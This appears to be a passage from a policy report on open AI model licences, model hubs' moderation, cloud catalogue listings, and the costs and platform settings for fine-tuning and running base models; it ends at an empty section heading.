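Many people who drop a model's licence probably just pick a familiar label when they upload their fine-tuned version, without meaning to evade the original terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. The labels differed in 14.98% of pairs, and most changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, but developers who changed the label on fine-tuned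 Gemma models most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT.

Licence labels change far more often when a model becomes part of an application. Jewitt and colleagues traced models from Hugging Face to the GitHub programs that load them. When a model had a licence written for machine learning, such as RAIL or Llama's, 4.2% of the links led to an application with the same kind of label and 77.9% to one labelled as permissive. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code model with use restrictions, 314 had dropped its label. An earlier audit by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a different sample and put the share that kept this kind of label at 0.4%.

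These figures do not show that 96% of applications break the rules. A program that downloads a model by name contains none of the model's weights, and programmers can license their own code as they like. The 2025 audit found that machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, but a programmer could do that in a separate file without changing the label. Someone who reads only the label will still not learn, for instance, that the model's licence forbids surveillance. None of these studies measured whether people used the models in forbidden ways.

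Developers often fail to meet even the light conditions of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. That text contains the permission and its conditions, so a cautious company may not want to rely on the label alone.

Many models still carry restrictive licences, although enforcement is weak. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with open-use licences had lost some of their share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly to models with acceptable-use policies. But some developers have loosened their terms, including DeepSeek, which replaced a custom licence containing use restrictions with the MIT licence.

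### What counts as open

OSI, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate one for AI in 2024. It requires open terms for the weights and code, and enough information about the training data for outsiders to understand how the developer built the model. An early proposal would have required the data itself, but the final version accepts detailed documentation where the developer cannot share it. Dolan told TechTarget that a stricter rule would have ruled out much open distribution, because developers often have no right to share their data. Fontana said there were still strong arguments that training data is the AI counterpart of source code.

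Whether a licence is open source and whether a model is open source are separate questions. The Linux Foundation submitted the OpenMDW 1.1 licence to OSI for approval on 13 August 2026. According to a message in the *For Approval* discussion, one participant, Simon Phipps, did not think the licence provided software freedom. OSI had not decided whether to approve it when the magazine Open Source For You covered the submission in *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review*.

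The G7 (2026) tried to standardise the vocabulary with four labels. The Open Source Initiative helped to prepare the digital ministers' text, which is dated 29 May and was published on 2 June. Every label requires the developer to release, free of charge, the weights and the code needed to run the model.

| Label | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | All of it | Open source |
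| Open Source AI | Required | All of it, or detailed information about any data the developer cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

Kimi K3, Llama and models under RAIL licences all fall into the last group. The analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models and classed 28 as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI and 20 as Weights Available AI. None met either definition of open source AI, and RedMonk concluded that the G7 was in effect replacing that term with "open weights".

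The labels are not binding, and the EU applies its own test of a free and open licence. The labels also do not distinguish between base and aligned weights, so a developer that publishes only an aligned model under Apache 2.0 gets the same label as one that also publishes the base checkpoint. The G7 asks anyone who calls an AI model open to state which components are available, and developers could use that statement to specify which checkpoints they have released.

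## How model hubs and cloud catalogues list, label and remove models

Most people get a base model through a host, which applies its own rules on top of the developer's licence. On a model hub such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, almost anyone can open an account and upload a model, and the company mostly acts afterwards, when somebody complains. For their cloud catalogues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google choose which models to list, agree terms with some of the developers and charge customers for access. An unreviewed base model can therefore be on a hub within minutes of its upload but may never appear in a cloud catalogue.

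### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, showed no change as of 21 October 2026. The restricted categories quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* include hate speech, harassment, non-consensual sexual content, any sexual content involving minors, terrorist content, other people's private information and material that infringes intellectual property.

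Moderators can't check a model's weights against these rules by looking at them, as they can with a picture or a comment, and what a base model writes depends on the prompt. If a moderator enters the opening of a racist pamphlet, the model will probably continue it, but so would almost any other base model. If Hugging Face judged models by their worst possible output, it would have to remove nearly all of them. Moderators are therefore likely to rely on outward signs, such as the model's name, its sample outputs and its uploader's stated purpose. Hugging Face evidently doesn't treat a lack of refusals as a violation in itself, since it hosts thousands of models that users have altered to stop refusing.

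Before uploading content, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could help generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The rule specifically mentions machine-learning artifacts. ConductAtlas lists the clause under the duties of Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. The obvious step for a base model's developer would be to filter such text out of the pretraining data, although O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering can durably suppress general tendencies such as toxicity.

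Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content if advances in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. For example, it could moderate a base model that turned out to be dangerous in biology, but developers cannot know in advance which models it would act against. The terms of service give the company further discretion over removals, and ConductAtlas advises organisations that keep important models on the site to hold local copies.

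### From a complaint to a removal

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face and give an ethical, legal, technical or other reason. The report opens a public discussion, as the company's *Moderation* explains. This lets the uploader respond and other users follow the dispute, but it may also draw attention to an abusive model or deter people who fear retaliation from reporting. Those people can write privately to the company's safety address instead.

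After reviewing a report, staff can ask the uploader for changes, remove the model from the rankings, add a warning label, disable access or suspend the account, among other measures quoted by ConductAtlas. An older post, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, describes two intermediate steps for models that the community flags as high risk. Staff may ask the uploader to gate the download or make the model private.

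The warning label reads "Not for all audiences". Visitors see a notice, click "View Content" and can then use the page as usual, so the label protects only people who come across a model by chance. Staff sometimes ask for the label themselves. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, an employee who posts as no-mad asked for it on one model's page.

Staff can also take something down until its owner fixes it. In *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad responded to a private report by telling the owner of an application on the site that its gallery broke the content policy. The owner could still edit the application and could have it reinstated by removing the material or adding guardrails, then replying. Base models can rarely be fixed so quickly, because reliably removing a subject from a model's weights may require retraining the model.

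The best-known removal of a language model from Hugging Face is that of GPT-4chan, which had no alignment training. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube audience, published it in June 2022. He made it by further training GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, on several years of posts from a 4chan board notorious for racism. He then had bots post thousands of the model's messages on the same board. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and soon disabled downloads, but copies remained available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive. Hugging Face could recognize the problem from the model's name, its training data and the bots, but it would have had none of these signs for an ordinary base model that could write similar posts from a suitable prompt.

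Copyright complaints have a separate procedure. A developer who finds an unauthorised copy of its model can send a takedown notice, as Meta did after the first Llama leaked. If the uploader files a valid objection, Hugging Face tells the developer, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action. This procedure can give a developer a quick remedy even if a court later decides that copyright does not protect weights. Uploaders who disagree with other moderation decisions can email a complaint to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

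### How consistently hubs apply their rules

Michael Veale of University College London and Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center studied how model platforms, including Hugging Face and the image-model site Civitai, moderate what users upload. In one of their examples, Hugging Face removed two models that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden, as reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. The case shows how hard it is to predict which of two similar models will stay up. It does not prove political bias, because moderators who wait for complaints will act on whatever people report.

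Most of the other evidence concerns models that make images or video, where the abuse is easier to recognise. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises a July 2026 test by the research group AI Forensics, in which seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nude pictures without any attempt to get around safeguards. It also reports that regulators in the EU and UK have taken an interest. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when a journalist sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, the company removed some and left others accessible.

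If Hugging Face misses models with an obviously abusive purpose, it is unlikely to catch a dangerous base model whose page describes it as a research tool. It cannot check each of its more than 3 million models by hand, and automatic scans for malicious code do not measure how well a model can answer questions about biological viruses.

Removing a model from one host may only move it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models that depict real people. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Civitai had given uploaders a short warning before the removals, which was fair to them but also gave the archivists time to act. The same could happen if a host announced the removal of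 a base model in advance. The largest models would be harder to save, because few volunteers can store and share more than a terabyte.

### What Nvidia's purchase has changed so far

On 3 September 2026 the chip company Nvidia said it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's hardware. He said the site had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets.

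Ownership of Hugging Face has not yet changed. Nvidia had held a minority stake since 2023, and the companies expect to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve (Clubic, *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l’IA ?*). In late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*), but officials had not then found a breach of competition law. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November and returned later that month, and the department was still reviewing Nvidia's deals on 26 November (The Korea Times, 2026, *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement*). Between Huang's resignation and return, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would keep supporting open-source AI (Mint,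 *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*).

Clubic puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at an estimated $150 million, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times that. A buyer would hardly pay so much for the current income alone, and the Justice Department is interested because of what else Nvidia would gain. Rival chipmakers distribute software and models through the site, and Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face AI* says the purchase could be seen as a way for Nvidia to secure a channel for its own products.

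Nvidia also publishes models, including more than 500 on Hugging Face. After the purchase, Nvidia would decide which models to feature, label or remove, while competing with many of the uploaders. It could favour its own models without deleting anyone's, for instance by changing how the site ranks them. Huang's promises cover hardware and the range of models, but he said nothing about ranking or who will hear appeals. Regulators could make the promises binding as a condition of approval; otherwise, Nvidia could abandon them later.

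But Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site full of models from all developers, because people who run open models often buy its chips. This might also make it slow to remove popular models.

### How a model gets into a cloud catalogue

Admission to a catalogue starts with a commercial choice. In *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said the six models it added in February 2026 offered frontier-class performance at much lower cost. Customers can infer what AWS thought would sell, but it is harder to learn which tests a model had to pass or whether AWS rejected any on safety grounds.

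The cloud companies divide their catalogues differently and often rename the parts, but the listings in their 2025 documentation fell into roughly three groups.

| Kind of listing | Examples | Where the model runs | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by the cloud company | Managed models on Amazon Bedrock; models "sold directly by Azure" in Microsoft's Foundry | The cloud company's own service | The cloud company runs and secures the service; the customer judges whether the outputs are suitable |
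| Offered by a partner | Commercial models in Amazon's SageMaker JumpStart; partner models in Foundry and in Google's Model Garden | The cloud company's machines, on the partner's terms | The partner supports the model; the customer judges the outputs |
| Open or community model | Public models in JumpStart; models from Hugging Face in Foundry and Model Garden | Usually machines that the customer rents | The customer checks the licence, tests the model and runs it |

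The group a catalogue places a model in matters more to a customer than whether the model is listed. A bank that buys a managed model can ask the cloud company for help when the service fails. If the bank instead deploys a community model on rented machines, its only support may be a discussion page on Hugging Face.

AWS's clearest commitments on managed models concern data. It says that third-party models on Bedrock run entirely on AWS infrastructure, that nobody trains models on customers' prompts, and that it does not share customers' content with the models' developers. A hospital could therefore use a Chinese model on Bedrock without sending patient records to China. These commitments don't cover what the model writes, and AWS tells customers who use publicly available models to check the output for bias and monitor the results themselves.

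Security checks also have a narrow purpose. Some formats for storing weights allow a file to contain code that runs when someone loads the model, so an attacker can hide malicious code in the file. In 2025 Microsoft said that it scanned prominent models in its catalogue for malware, known vulnerabilities and signs of tampering. Google's documentation described similar checks on files from featured partners. For models from Hugging Face, Google relied on the hub's own scans and blocked any that those scans marked as unsafe.

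Such scans protect the customer's computers from malicious code in a model's files. A base model with detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens would pass them if its files contained no such code. Microsoft went further with a few prominent models and said in January 2025 that it had red-teamed DeepSeek R1, meaning that testers had deliberately tried to make it misbehave. The test covered only the aligned model as released.

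### How many listed models are base models

None of the cloud companies appears to publish a count of the base models in its catalogue. The model names in AWS's launch announcements offer one way to estimate the share on Bedrock. None of the 18 models in *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (December 2025) or the six more in the announcement of 10 February 2026 has "base" or "pretrained" in its name.

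Many of the names clearly refer to aligned models. Kimi K2 Thinking and Magistral Small are reasoning models, Qwen3 Coder Next is a programming assistant, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models classify content according to a written policy. Others, such as Gemma 3 27B, are ambiguous. Google published both base and aligned versions of that model, and the name on AWS's list could refer to either, although a service for companies building assistants would almost certainly use the aligned version.

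The sample covers only the managed models in two AWS launches. JumpStart, whose public models run on machines that customers rent, has listed base models. In July 2024, for example, AWS offered both the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 there.

AWS could have chosen base models for at least some of these listings, because Mistral published a base version of Mistral Large 3 and Moonshot published one of Kimi K2. But AWS's documentation page *Moonshot AI*, which predates Kimi K3's arrival, lists only Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5. The most likely reason is low demand. Companies pay for managed access by the amount of text a model processes, and few want to send millions of requests to a base model. A team that wants a base model for continued pretraining needs the weights, which it can download for free.

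### Kimi K3 on Bedrock

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. AWS customers could use the model without waiting for a catalogue listing, by renting machines from AWS, downloading the weights and running it themselves. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, apparently a repost of an AWS article, explains two ways to do this. Few customers were likely to try, because a model with 2.8 trillion weights needs a large group of expensive machines.

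Moonshot therefore stood to gain from the cloud companies, which had a reason to negotiate because K3's licence requires large commercial hosts to make a separate agreement. In late August, three unnamed people told Reuters that Moonshot was discussing such agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services. The three cloud companies declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond.

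One of the sources said the parties had not settled how to split the revenue, who would have access to data or how to audit the number of tokens. Moonshot would want to check the cloud company's token counts because its income would depend on them, but AWS promises not to share customers' content with developers. An auditor trusted by both sides could probably verify the counts without reading any of the text.

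In September, AWS announced that K3 was generally available on Bedrock, according to *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*, a Vietnamese report from Điện tử Ứng dụng. AWS said that customers could use K3 in every Bedrock region, with the same access controls, encryption and audit tools as its other models. A company that already used Bedrock could thus add K3 without building new controls for it.

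The terms of the deal are less certain. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), a short item published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai on 21 September, reported that the rumoured revenue sharing with foreign clouds had taken effect. It said, without naming a source, that Moonshot was pursuing such deals with several foreign cloud companies, with payments based on customers' use of the model. It cited official information from Alibaba's cloud platform for a similar arrangement there. *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地*, from the Hong Kong outlet 經濟通, also reported that the revenue sharing had begun. Neither item quotes AWS on the subject.

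AWS and Moonshot very probably have an agreement, because AWS is far above the revenue limit in K3's licence and would otherwise be breaking its terms. Nothing public confirms that Moonshot obtained 30%, or that the payments depend on usage. AWS listed K3 even though US officials had accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model and one had raised the possibility of sanctions.

The listing does not help anyone who wants a base model, because Moonshot appears to have published only the aligned version of K3.

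### Are catalogues a useful control point?

A government that wants to limit the use of an open model can talk to the handful of cloud companies that host it, though it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. These companies know who their customers are and can stop serving the model at any time. This matters more for larger models. If hardly anyone can afford to run K3 privately, most of its business users will depend on a host, and three or four companies would cut many of them off if they stopped serving it.

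When a cloud catalogue removes an open model, the weights remain available elsewhere. A customer who loses K3 on Bedrock could turn to smaller hosts, some of which already have revenue-sharing agreements with Moonshot, according to Reuters. The customer could even rent machines from AWS and run K3 there. To prevent that, AWS would have to monitor what customers run on rented machines, and many customers use those machines because they want privacy. A catalogue listing hardly matters for a small model such as Ling-3.0-tiny, because a good desktop computer can run it.

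Removing a model from a catalogue is also a poor way to prevent some harms, such as biological attacks. Catalogue customers are mostly companies with contracts and billing addresses, and Amodei's argument that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks applies to most of them. Someone planning an attack would have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records. Removal is better suited to aims such as reducing the developer's income or keeping a faulty model out of banks and hospitals.

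Cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. Bedrock is an important sales channel for Anthropic and OpenAI, as 經濟通 points out. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. A cloud company could cite safety to exclude an open model that threatens one of these investments, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the concern was real. It might also keep a risky model for the revenue. If Moonshot takes 30% of K3's revenue, the cloud company keeps 70% before its costs and would lose that share by withdrawing the model.

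Amazon seems to have cared more about selling access to K3 than about protecting its investment in Anthropic. It listed K3, a cheap competitor to Anthropic's models, while officials were accusing K3's developer of stealing from Anthropic. This one case does not show how Amazon would treat a model that took more business from Anthropic, or one that failed a safety test. Such decisions would be easier to judge if catalogues published their admission criteria and their reasons for each removal, especially if an outside body could review them.

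The catalogues have even less influence over base models, because the managed services seem to list few or none and people who want base weights usually download them. Hubs are closer to where copies start to spread. If Hugging Face and ModelScope both disabled a dangerous base model within hours of its upload, fewer people would have a copy to pass on, and a very large model might not spread much further. Disabling it after a few weeks of downloads would achieve much less.

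## How catalogue settings decide who can fine-tune and run a base model

Anyone can copy a base model from a hub, but running or training a large one takes processors that most people have to rent. The companies that rent them out, or run models for customers, decide which kinds of model they accept, in which regions and with which training methods. They also decide whether customers may download the trained weights. These settings can prevent customers from training or running a base model on a service even if its licence allows every use.

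### Five routes to a working model

Each route in the table gives the user more control than the one above it, and more work.

| Route | Who can see the prompts | Who can stop the user | Can the user take tuned weights away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted endpoint | The host | The host | There are none to take |
| Managed fine-tuning | The host, which also receives the training data | The host | Depends on the service |
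| Importing one's own weights | The host | The host | The user already has a copy |
| Rented machine | Normally only the user | The cloud company, by ending the rental | Yes |
| Own hardware | Only the user | Nobody, at a distance | Yes |

With a hosted endpoint, the user sends prompts to a model that the host has already set up. The host could read the text it handles, so the user's privacy depends on the contract. Google Cloud promises not to share prompts or responses with third parties, including when customers call open models. The host can also withdraw the model. Doubleword, which hosts open models, shut down its endpoint for Thinking Machines' Inkling on 30 October 2026, about three and a half months after the weights came out (Doubleword, *Inkling*). Its customers could still run Inkling themselves, but the model's 975 billion weights take about 490 GB at 4 bits each, so they would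 need at least seven processors with 80 GB of memory each.

In managed fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the service trains a copy of a listed model. Whether the customer can export the tuned model varies even within one catalogue. Google lets customers export the weights of open models they have tuned, but does not let them export its partners' commercial models.

Importing suits someone who has trained a model elsewhere and wants a cloud company to run it. The company can end the service, but the customer keeps the original files and can move them to another host. Someone who rents a machine instead also chooses the software and what to log.

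A developer's terms may apply whichever of these routes a user takes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), for example, covers downloaded weights and any modified version of them.

### What the large platforms accept

The next table compares three cloud platforms on the dates shown. The Amazon column covers models trained elsewhere and draws on AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*. The Microsoft column draws on Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, and the Google column draws on Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* and *Deploy models with custom weights*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Quantised weights are compressed, for example to 4 bits each.

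| | Amazon Bedrock: import (8 August 2026) | Microsoft Foundry: fine-tuning (21 May 2026) | Google: fine-tuning (25 November 2026) and import (24 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Any that meets the limits below | None labelled as base among four open models | Llama 3.1 8B for fine-tuning; several more for import |
| Training methods | Training happens elsewhere | Supervised, with LoRA | Supervised, full or with LoRA; distillation from a larger model |
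| Customer's own weights | Mistral, Mixtral, Flan, GPTBigCode, gpt-oss, and listed Llama and Qwen types | For further tuning, only OpenAI models already tuned there | Listed versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi-4 and gpt-oss |
| Main limits | Text models under 200 GB; context under 128,000 tokens | Training files under 512 MB, in chat format | No quantised weights on import; one tuning job at a time guaranteed by default |
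| Taking weights away | The customer already has them | Copies within the customer's Azure organisation | Yes, from the customer's storage |
| Regions | Frankfurt, Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon | No standard regional training for open models | Six for fine-tuning; all Model Garden regions for import |

Few base models are on the managed fine-tuning lists. Google Cloud advertises more than 200 models in its catalogue, and customers can fine-tune 24 of them in the managed service. Of those 24, only Llama 3.1 8B is clearly a base model. The documentation can be misleading because it uses "base model" for any model a customer starts from, including those with "Instruct" in their names.

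Google also lets customers fine-tune their own checkpoint, or one from Hugging Face, if it has the same architecture as a model on its fine-tuning list. The list includes the aligned Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same architecture as the Llama 3.1 70B base model. A customer should therefore be able to fine-tune that base model by supplying the weights, even though it is not listed.

Accepting only listed architectures disadvantages developers who design their own. AI2's OLMo is on neither Amazon's nor Google's import list, so people who want to run its many checkpoints have to use another service. Amazon also limits imports to 200 GB, which at two bytes per weight holds 100 billion weights, too few for Ling-3.0-flash-base.

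The sign-up requirements mostly concern payment and permissions. Google requires a cloud project with billing switched on, and Microsoft requires an Azure subscription and a role that controls who in the customer's organisation may train and deploy models. A billing account helps the provider trace the account holder, but it is weak evidence of how they intend to use a model.

Acceptable-use terms can come from the cloud company, the model's developer or both. AWS makes customers responsible for following the licence of any model they import. For Claude, a closed model, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* also binds customers to Anthropic's usage policy and Anthropic's list of supported countries. An open model's developer could negotiate similar terms with a cloud company, but a customer who disliked them could download the weights and use the model another way.

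### A specialist training service

Tinker, the fine-tuning service run by Thinking Machines, gives customers more control over training than an ordinary managed service. The customer's own program controls each step, and Tinker does the computing. The program requests sample text, scores it, has Tinker calculate how the weights should change, and then applies the change. A researcher can therefore try a new kind of reward without managing any processors. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, and customers can download any checkpoint they have saved, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*.

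In April 2026, seven of the 22 models in Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* were base models, including Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The company advised customers to choose a base model only for research or if they planned to do all the alignment training themselves. By mid-May, according to its *Model Deprecations*, it had scheduled all seven for retirement on 12 June. It recommended replacing both the Llama and DeepSeek models with a Qwen base model that has 35 billion weights, half as many as the Llama model and about a twentieth as many as the DeepSeek model.

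Thinking Machines says it may retire a model when a better version arrives or when few customers use it. A company that wants the best current result may not mind, but a researcher halfway through an experiment cannot switch base models and still compare the results. Most customer projects on Tinker's website that name a starting model used an aligned one, which suggests why base models might be a low priority. The investment firm Bridgewater, for instance, trained Qwen3-235B to pick out relevant financial news. The examples were chosen for marketing, so they are only weak evidence of what customers use.

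Tinker's terms give Thinking Machines Lab much of the oversight that it loses when people download weights. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to review customers' content by hand or with software, suspend accounts that pose a security risk, and change features according to a customer's location. The company promises not to train its own models on that content. The terms permit monitoring but do not require it, so they do not show how much takes place. The monitoring also covers only activity on Tinker, so a customer who trains an adapter there, downloads it and combines it with public base weights can use the result unobserved.

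A training service can also provide a stage between closed and open release. On 5 November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab offered Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion weights, for fine-tuning on Tinker while keeping the weights closed. It planned to publish them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). A developer could do the same with a base checkpoint and see how its first customers train it before deciding whether to publish the weights, which can't be undone.

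### Why chat endpoints are awkward for base models

A chat endpoint joins messages into a single text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Aligned models have learned what those markers mean, but a base model may have seen few or none, so it may fail to answer the request, or answer it and then write the user's next question.

The markers also interfere with the usual way of prompting a base model. Suppose a novelist who wants names for invented villages types "Villages of the northern valley: 1. Aldermere 2." A base model that receives exactly this text will probably supply another village. But a chat endpoint adds a marker to close the user's turn and another to open the assistant's reply, so the text no longer breaks off in the middle of a list and the model is less likely to continue it.

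Some services avoid the problem by accepting plain prompts. Google accepts them for models that customers import but uses the chat method for the open models it manages itself. AWS has a chat interface called Converse and a more basic one called InvokeModel. AWS's *Code samples for custom model import* explains that imported models with OpenAI's gpt-oss architecture need InvokeModel, which accepts either plain completion or chat requests for them.

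Chat formats restrict training too. Microsoft requires every training example to be a conversation, but a collection of Latvian newspapers has no user or assistant turns. A team could format each article as the assistant's reply, but this would train the model to respond to messages with articles instead of continuing its pretraining. Google also accepts pairs of prompts and completions, which are closer to ordinary text but still designed for examples rather than a large body of documents.

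### What a 70-billion-parameter base model needs

Llama 3.1 70B shows how quickly hardware requirements grow. At two bytes per weight, its 70 billion weights take 140 GB, so running it requires at least two 80 GB processors. Two processors leave 20 GB for the text in progress. Each token takes about 0.33 MB, so 20 GB holds roughly 60,000 tokens, shared among all current users.

Full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per weight. Two bytes hold the weight itself and two hold its gradient, the direction in which training should move it. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the training program uses to set the size of each step. The total is

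70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB

before counting activations, the intermediate results that training also has to store.

LoRA avoids most of this. One of the model's weight matrices, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and uses

W + BA

where B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together A and B contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Adding such pairs to all the main matrices in the model gives about 207 million numbers to train, and at 16 bytes each they take 3.3 GB. The frozen weights still have to be in memory.

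| Task | Memory before activations and text in progress | Fewest 80 GB processors |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model at 2 bytes per weight | 140 GB | 2 |
| Run it quantised to 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| LoRA with the original weights at 2 bytes | About 143 GB | 2 |
| LoRA with the original weights at 4 bits | About 38 GB | 1 |

In practice a team would probably use 16 processors for full fine-tuning, because cloud companies commonly rent them eight to a machine and activations need the extra memory.

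The suppliers disagree about how much quality is lost by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, whose service depends on LoRA, says it can match full fine-tuning with the right setup. Google says full fine-tuning has higher potential quality. The difference probably depends on how much the model has to learn. A team can use a small adapter to teach a model to answer in a new format, but it has a stronger reason to train all the weights if it wants to teach the model Latvian from billions of tokens.

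A common estimate of the computation for full training is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For 70 billion weights and 10 billion tokens, this gives 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second per processor, the run takes about 2,900 processor-hours, or nearly eight days on 16 processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, it would cost about $8,750, plus storage, staff and any failed attempts.

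Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens needs a thousandth of that computation, so it would take about 11 minutes on the same 16 processors and cost less than $10 at the assumed price. The hard part of such a short job is getting 16 processors at once and setting them up, which a managed service does for the user.

Running the model on two processors at $3 an hour each costs $144 a day, whether or not anyone sends a prompt. LLM Reference, an independent listing site, gives Tinker's price for Inkling, a much larger model, as $1.87 per million input tokens and $4.68 per million output tokens. At that price, $144 would buy about 31 million output tokens. People who send only occasional prompts therefore save money with a hosted endpoint, if they can find one that offers a base model.

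### How the settings affect three users

A university group studying how base models respond to alignment training could fully fine-tune a 7-billion-weight OLMo checkpoint without using the catalogues, because the job takes about 112 GB of memory, which two rented processors can provide. Experiments at 70 billion weights are harder. Tinker would have managed the processors for the group, but it was due to retire Llama 3.1 70B in June. Any adapters the group had downloaded by then would still work with Meta's public weights. On Google's platform, the group could supply the base weights itself, but the default quota guarantees only one job at a time, so a comparison of ten training methods might have to run one job after another unless Google raised the limit.

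Universities can also ask for special treatment. Thinking Machines invites universities that want wide access to Tinker to get in touch, and its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) allows academic applicants. These offers help individual groups but make access depend on whom the company chooses to support.

A start-up in Nairobi that wants to build a Swahili assistant would have to send its data abroad to use Amazon's import service or Google's fine-tuning service, because neither is offered in an African region. Customers or privacy laws may not allow that for medical questions. The start-up could instead have Google fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on public Swahili text, then export the weights and run them in Nairobi. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary desktop computer. This works because Google allows the export and the model is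 small. A 70-billion-weight model would require much better hardware in Nairobi.

Microsoft employee davevoutila (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere*, named regional availability and the cost of experimentation as customers' two main obstacles to fine-tuning. Microsoft responded by offering fine-tuning in a dozen more regions, and later offered training for o4-mini from more than 13 regions (Microsoft, 2026). Both expansions were for OpenAI's closed models, so they do not help a start-up that wants base weights.

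The third user is a German insurer whose compliance department wants claims data to stay in the country. Microsoft guarantees data residency for its standard regional training, but does not offer that training for open models. Google stores data for its hosted open models in the region the customer selects, but warns that the place of processing may vary. Amazon fits best, because the insurer could rent machines in Frankfurt, train the 70-billion-weight base model there and import the result into Bedrock in the same region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import is now available in the Europe (Frankfurt)* (2025) announced the import option in March 2025. The model is 140 GB, which is within the size limit.

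Importing the model into Bedrock also lets the insurer use Amazon's Guardrails to filter prompts and responses. An external filter is especially useful for a base model, although it does not make the model a dependable assistant. The insurer would have had fewer regions to choose from if it had customised a model within Bedrock. The January draft of AWS's *Prerequisites for deploying a custom model for on-demand inference* (2026) limited on-demand use of such models to Northern Virginia and Oregon.

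All three users can get a base model working, but the insurer can do so most easily because it can pay for machines and staff. The start-up depends most on a single setting, the right to export. If Google withdrew that right, the start-up would have to send its customers' questions to another continent or learn to manage rented processors.

### Whether size makes the catalogue a gate

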